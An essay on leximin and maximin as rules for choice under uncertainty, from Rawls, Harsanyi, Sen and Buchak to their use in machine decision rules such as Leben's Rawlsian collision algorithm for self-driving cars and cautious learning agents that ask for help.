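As k grows, then, the ranking of any two acts settles on leximin's. This is compatible with Arrow's claim that maximin is the limiting case. Using a similar formula, with powers instead of exponentials, he shows that the value of a policy approaches its minimum utility as risk aversion grows. The results are compatible because the values approach the minimum while the order approaches leximin's. With an exponent of 1, the lowest I would use for illustration, Arrow's formula gives about 0.71 for act A and 0.78 for act B.

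With an exponent of 5, both values are within 0.001 of 1, the minimum the two acts share, but B's is still higher. B's value is higher at every exponent, so the acts never tie.

*Extreme inequality aversion without separability* (2007) credits Hammond, Meyer and Lambert with the formal result linking leximin to extreme inequality aversion for social preferences of the expected-utility type, which assume separability. Without that assumption, extreme inequality aversion leads to a wider class of rules. These rules all give priority to the worst-off whenever the worst-off have a preference, but they can break ties differently.

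No fixed k reproduces leximin in every table. With k = 1, the score ranks (0, 100) above (0.1, 0.1), whereas leximin ranks it below. A k of 7 corrects this case but fails if the second act is (0.01, 0.01). The score changes smoothly with the outcomes, so it cannot always match leximin's ranking, which is discontinuous. In any one table with finitely many acts, however, a large enough k gives leximin's ranking. Someone who follows leximin in that table chooses as an extremely risk-averse person would if they thought the states equally likely.

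This limit would be nearly as extreme if the probabilities were known. If both jobs carried some risk of death, a sufficiently risk-averse person would choose the one with the lower probability of death, however small the difference and however much better the other job was in other respects.

### Can such caution be reasonable?

Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general rule for choice under uncertainty. He thought it plausible when the chooser has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other acts. The choice between the job offers fails the first two of these conditions, since the jobseeker knows that a crash is very unlikely and badly wants the better job. Rawls can therefore agree with Harsanyi that the jobseeker should take the job in Chicago.

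Harsanyi answers that maximin is reasonable only when the act it recommends has the highest, or nearly the highest, expected utility. Suppose a safe act yields 10 in both states, while a risky act yields 0 in the bad state and 10.1 in the good one. Expected utility favours the safe act unless the probability of the bad state is below about 1 in 100, so Harsanyi is right about most probabilities. He and Rawls still disagree about someone who cannot tell whether the probability is above or below 1 in 100. Harsanyi would have this person settle on a probability, while Rawls would allow them to take the safe act without one.

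Rawls's conditions support leximin's tie-break less well than they support maximin. When two acts share a worst outcome, neither choice rules it out, so the danger of that outcome is no reason to prefer either act. Someone who cares very little about gains above the minimum should still accept an improvement that makes no outcome worse, as strong dominance requires. But this gives them no reason to choose (0, 5.01, 5.01) over (0, 5, 1000). To justify that choice, one would have to show that the conditions hold again for the second-worst outcomes, and that 5 is hard to accept when 5.01 is not.

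Even in the theory of justice, Rawls came to put less weight on the maximin rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* reports his later view that the rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. Some rival principles also protect basic liberties and guarantee a social minimum, so their worst outcomes are not intolerable. His distinction between the standard of fairness and the rule of choice protects the difference principle from the job-offer example, but it does not protect leximin as a rule for choosing between acts.

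Sen noted of the equity axiom that ignoring the sizes of gains and losses is easier to defend when nobody can compare them. The same defence applies to choices between acts. If the chooser can compare only levels, the jump between (1, 100) and (1 − ε, 100) looks less strange. Sen accepts that the defence fails once we can also compare gains and losses.

A single chooser can often make that comparison. Harsanyi measures the strength of people's preferences by the risks they will take. If someone pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that the $1,000 is worth at least 1,000 times as much to them as the $5. This method requires knowing the lottery's probabilities, but not those of the states in the decision at hand. A chooser can therefore know that one outcome is much better than another without knowing how likely the states are.

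Someone who knows the sizes of gains and losses can still consider who is worse off instead of simply adding them up. Sen imagines a speaker who rates two people's welfare at 2 and 5 under one arrangement and at 0 and 10 under another. The speaker recommends the first, although its total is lower. This recommendation is compatible even with expected utility theory if the speaker assigns 0, 2, 5 and 10 the values 0, 4, 7 and 10, which gives the first arrangement a total of 11 and the second a total of 10. Such values favour the worse-off without giving them absolute priority.

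Sen's main reservation about leximin was that it lets one person's interests override those of a billion others. The parallel worry that it lets one state override a billion others is weaker, because the billion may be one state divided very finely. But a defender of leximin cannot dismiss the number of states as irrelevant, since leximin's tie-breaks depend on it.

### Buchak's middle position

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight but not absolute priority. It starts with an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the distinct outcomes in rising order are u₁, u₂, …, uₘ, and pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ, the act's value is

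u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₘ)(uₘ − uₘ₋₁).

The function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that occur in only some states count for less.

Buchak's example is a choice between a secure job worth 4 and a start-up job worth 1 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.29 and 7 with probability 0.01. The start-up job's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the secure job's. For a cautious chooser with r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so she stays in the secure job. Better prospects at the start-up could change that decision, but under maximin or leximin they could do so only if the worst outcome also improved.

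With two equally likely states, r(p) = p² gives the worse outcome a weight of three quarters and the better outcome a weight of one quarter. The chooser then prefers (1 − ε, 100) to (1, 1) for any ε below 33, so the preference does not reverse as soon as ε rises above zero. The rule also respects strong dominance when every state has a positive probability, so it breaks maximin's ties without leximin's extreme caution.

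Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident, and so misses many good things, may be coherent, but most of us would think they give the worst case too much importance. When we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, Buchak thinks we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Suppose an acquaintance's sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do little good but no harm. We should apply ice, and would have reason to use heat only if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

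Leximin is also the limit of Buchak's rule when the states are equally likely and r(p) is p raised to ever higher powers. As the power rises, each improvement gets very little weight compared with the one below it. Asheim and Zuber (2012), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, prove a related result for infinite sequences of generations, with weights that fall from each rank to the next.

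Unlike leximin, Buchak's rule needs probabilities and measurable utilities. For choices in the original position, Buchak assumes that people have an equal chance of being each member of society. This assumption expresses the moral idea that everyone counts equally, rather than a belief based on evidence. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects that it requires people to know how many members each social class would have under each principle, which they could not know for some principles. Equal probabilities are harder to defend in individual choice, because states have no moral claim to equal treatment. If the chooser assigns equal probabilities to the states anyway, dividing a state can change the ranking, as it can under leximin and the Laplace rule.

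## Leximin in decision rules for cautious machines

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule of this kind for driverless cars to use when every manoeuvre would endanger someone. He offered it as an alternative to the utilitarian solution. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre. It then selects the manoeuvre that a self-interested person would choose in the original position, without knowing which of the people involved they were.

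The columns of the table therefore stand for people again, as they did for Rawls and Sen, and the entries are probabilities of survival. The car uses the rule to share out risks among people, and because it has the probabilities, it is not deciding under ignorance.

### Leben's collision algorithm

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about the article, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. The car will hit the pedestrians even if it brakes, and it will hit a wall if it swerves.

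| Manoeuvre | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Keep the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If several manoeuvres tie, "mask" the tied value and repeat the first two steps.
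4. If no values remain and the manoeuvres still tie, choose between them at random.

Under maximin, the car brakes because the pedestrians' chance of survival if it brakes (0.05) is higher than the passenger's if it swerves (0.01). It does so although swerving would save nearly three more people on average. Leximin also selects braking, since there is no tie to break. If the two chances were swapped, the car would swerve.

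Leben replies that braking looks less strange to someone who doesn't know which of the five they will be. But a person with an equal chance of being any of them would survive with probability 0.24 if the car brakes and 0.79 if it swerves. To block this calculation, Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, adopts Rawls's "thick" veil of ignorance, which hides how many people receive each outcome. The chooser knows that somebody would have a 0.05 chance of surviving, but not whether that is four people or four million.

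The third step doesn't specify whether the car masks one copy of a tied value or all of them. Leben says that in an earlier paper he masked every copy, a procedure he now calls Maximin+. This is the same rule as set-based leximin. Suppose that five people each lose 99 units if the machine does nothing, one other person loses 99 units if it intervenes, and everyone else loses nothing. Maximin+ masks every loss of 99, which leaves only zeros, so it chooses at random. Leximin masks one loss of 99 for each option. Four such losses then remain if the machine does nothing and none if it intervenes, so leximin saves the five.

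Leben now prefers leximin because Maximin+ is indifferent between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. He still thinks Rawls would have chosen Maximin+. The thick veil explains why, since people who don't know how many others share an outcome cannot count its copies. Leben answers that it matters whether you could turn out to be either of two better-off people or only one. This is a reason to count people, but doing so requires knowing how many people share each outcome, which the thick veil hides.

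### How often would the tie-break matter?

Leximin saves the five only if the losses are exactly equal. If the one person would have a 0.0099 chance of surviving and each of the five would have a 0.01 chance, leximin puts the five at risk instead. It would do the same if there were five thousand people rather than five. Leben wants the car to estimate harm from its speed and angle relative to each person, the person's age and size, and how well protected they are. Estimates this fine-grained would almost never tie, so a car that used leximin would nearly always behave like one that used maximin.

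The designer could create ties by sorting the chances into bands, for example by treating all chances below 0.1 as equal. The car would then swerve in the case above, because one person would be in the lowest band instead of four. But, like maximin, the rule would fail to prefer some improvements that make nobody worse off, such as raising one person's chance from 0.01 to 0.09.

Another problem arises when the rule is applied to each person's chance of survival instead of to outcomes. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to kill exactly one of five people, each equally likely to be the victim. Another gives one particular person a 0.21 chance of dying and leaves the other four safe. The lowest chances of survival are 0.8 and 0.79, so leximin selects the first manoeuvre, even though everyone would probably live under the second.

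### Gains, levels and small risks

In the book, Leben compares how much each person gains or loses, not how well off they end up. In one of his examples, Ethan starts with 12 units of basic goods such as health and opportunity, and Sean starts with 34. The first act would leave Ethan with 33 and Sean with 48, gains of 21 and 14. The second would leave them with 28 and 59, gains of 16 and 25. Maximin and leximin both select the second act, because its smallest gain is 16 instead of 14. If they compared final levels, both would select the first act, because its lowest level is 33 instead of 28. Comparing gains therefore favours Sean here, although Ethan starts with less and ends with less under either act.

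Whether leximin is applied to levels or losses also matters in collisions if the car considers how many years people have left, as Leben thinks it could. Suppose the car must hit either someone with 30 healthy years ahead or someone with 5, and being hit lowers a person's chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.01. The younger person would have 0.3 expected healthy years if hit, and the older person 0.05. Leximin applied to these levels protects the older person, who would be left with less. Applied to losses, it protects the younger person, who would lose 29.4 expected years, compared with 4.9 for the older person.

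The algorithm can also penalise precautions. If the car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben replies that such dilemmas are too rare to discourage anyone from wearing a helmet, which seems right. He also denies that the car is unfair to the careful rider, because it does not aim to harm anyone and because a rule chosen in the original position is fair by definition. That reply works only for people who already accept that the original position leads to leximin.

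Very small risks cause problems outside collisions. Leben imagines a robot shop assistant that refuses to sell cigarettes because a pack lowers the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004 per cent. He proposes to solve this through consent. If the customer prefers smoking to the extra safety, the robot must revise its figures to match. This works when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. But a pedestrian has not agreed to a stranger's car journey, and Leben accepts that there is no time to ask the pedestrian before a crash.

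His design for steering a car handles small risks differently. The destination pulls the car, and each obstacle pushes it with a force that depends on the risk to the worst-off person in a collision. The car follows the sum of these forces. A strong enough pull can therefore overcome a push, as Leben acknowledges, whereas leximin would never permit a risk of death for the sake of convenience. The design also loses leximin's tie-break, because hitting one person and hitting five produce the same push if the worst-off person's risk is the same.

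No other way of assigning a single number to each collision would fully restore leximin if chances can take any value between 0 and 1. For two people, leximin ranks (m, 1) above (m, m) for every m below 1, so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of m cannot overlap, because a higher minimum always ranks higher. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more values of m than fractions. A computer that stores only finitely many values could use such scores, but the smallest step in the lowest chance would have to outweigh every change in the others.

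### Machines with several objectives

Leben also applies maximin within a single life. If a robot doesn't know how someone weighs health against freedom, it should choose the act whose worse result on the two is best. The columns now stand for objectives. In work on machines that learn to pursue several objectives, "leximin" sometimes means a different rule, which ranks the objectives in a fixed order and considers a later one only when the earlier ones tie. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are ordered this way, requiring a robot first to avoid harming humans, then to obey them, then to protect itself.

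Leximin and a fixed order of priorities can select different acts. Suppose act X scores 3 for safety and 9 for speed, while act Y scores 4 for safety and 1 for speed. A fixed order with safety first selects Y. Leximin selects X, because X's lowest score is 3 and Y's is 1. But leximin's result depends on the units. If the designer multiplies all the speed scores by ten, Y's lowest score becomes 4, X's stays at 3, and leximin selects Y. A fixed order needs no common scale, but it gives safety priority even when safety is already high and speed is very poor.

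A softer rule applies a curve that flattens as scores rise, such as the exponential formula used earlier for risk aversion, to each score and then adds the results. With k = 1, raising an objective from −1 to 0 adds about 1.7 to the total, while raising another from 5 to 50 adds less than 0.01. The machine puts most of its effort into whatever is going badly, without giving it absolute priority. But it nearly ignores large gains elsewhere, unless the designer chooses a curve that flattens more slowly.

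A designer may also be unsure what the machine should value. She could list several candidate utility functions, shift each one so that shutting the machine down immediately has an expected score of 0, and have the machine maximise the lowest expected score. It would never choose an act that any candidate ranks below shutting down. But an act that scores 0, 3 and 5 on three candidates ties with shutting down, which scores 0 on all three. Maximin permits either option, while leximin requires the machine to choose the act.

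That is an improvement if the list covers everything worth protecting. If it doesn't, leximin will make the machine act for the slightest gain on the list, regardless of how this affects what was omitted. For a machine meant to disturb the world as little as possible, breaking ties in favour of shutting down may be safer.

### Learning to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tested a rule that can be nearly as cautious as maximin but relies on probabilities. Their agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven possible actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards for digits, then tested the agent on pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

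The agent repeatedly draws N networks at random and adjusts its behaviour to do better according to the k networks that predict the worst results. If k equals N, this is ordinary averaging. If k is 1 and N is large, it is close to maximin. The networks all predict that asking for help earns 0.25, but their predictions for the other actions differ when the picture shows a boot, so a cautious agent asks for help.

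When the agent dealt with one picture at a time, the most cautious version, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures, compared with less than 2 per cent for an agent that relied on a single network. On familiar digits, the cautious agent asked for help only 2 per cent of the time. When it had to find one way of behaving for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on at most 29 per cent of them. In that case, the worst networks were chosen by their average across many pictures rather than separately for each picture. The agent's caution therefore depended on how the researchers grouped its decisions as well as on the rule.

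With k = 1, this rule is a case of Buchak's and values an act by the average of the lowest outcome in N random draws. If one draw has probability p of yielding at least a certain outcome, all N draws do so with probability pᴺ, which gives Buchak's formula with r(p) = pᴺ. When the possibilities are equally likely, the rule therefore approaches leximin as N grows. For example, acts A and D from the first table have outcomes 1, 4, 6 and 1, 1, 50. D scores higher with up to three draws, but A, which leximin prefers, scores higher with four or more.

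With 20 draws, A's lead is less than 0.001, so a small error in the estimates could reverse it. The rule has one clear advantage over leximin, which is that splitting a state does not change its ranking of the acts, because it uses probabilities.

### When no act is safe

Asking for help works because its reward is guaranteed, but some decisions offer no such act. Suppose a machine advises on a danger that could cause human extinction whatever people do. Of ten possible states, extinction follows in one if people take precautions and in nine if they don't. Let extinction be 0 and survival 100. Maximin ranks the two acts equally because the worst outcome of each is 0. Leximin recommends precautions because they lead to extinction in fewer states. If the states are equally likely, this minimises the probability of extinction. If nobody knows how likely they are, the recommendation depends on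 how the designer divided the possibilities into states.

Suppose taking no precautions would make people's lives slightly more pleasant before extinction, so that extinction scores 1 instead of 0 for that act. Maximin and leximin then both recommend taking no precautions, although this leads to extinction in nine states out of ten. The designer could avoid this by giving every extinction the same score, but the machine would then give no weight to making people's last years better, even when this made nothing else worse.
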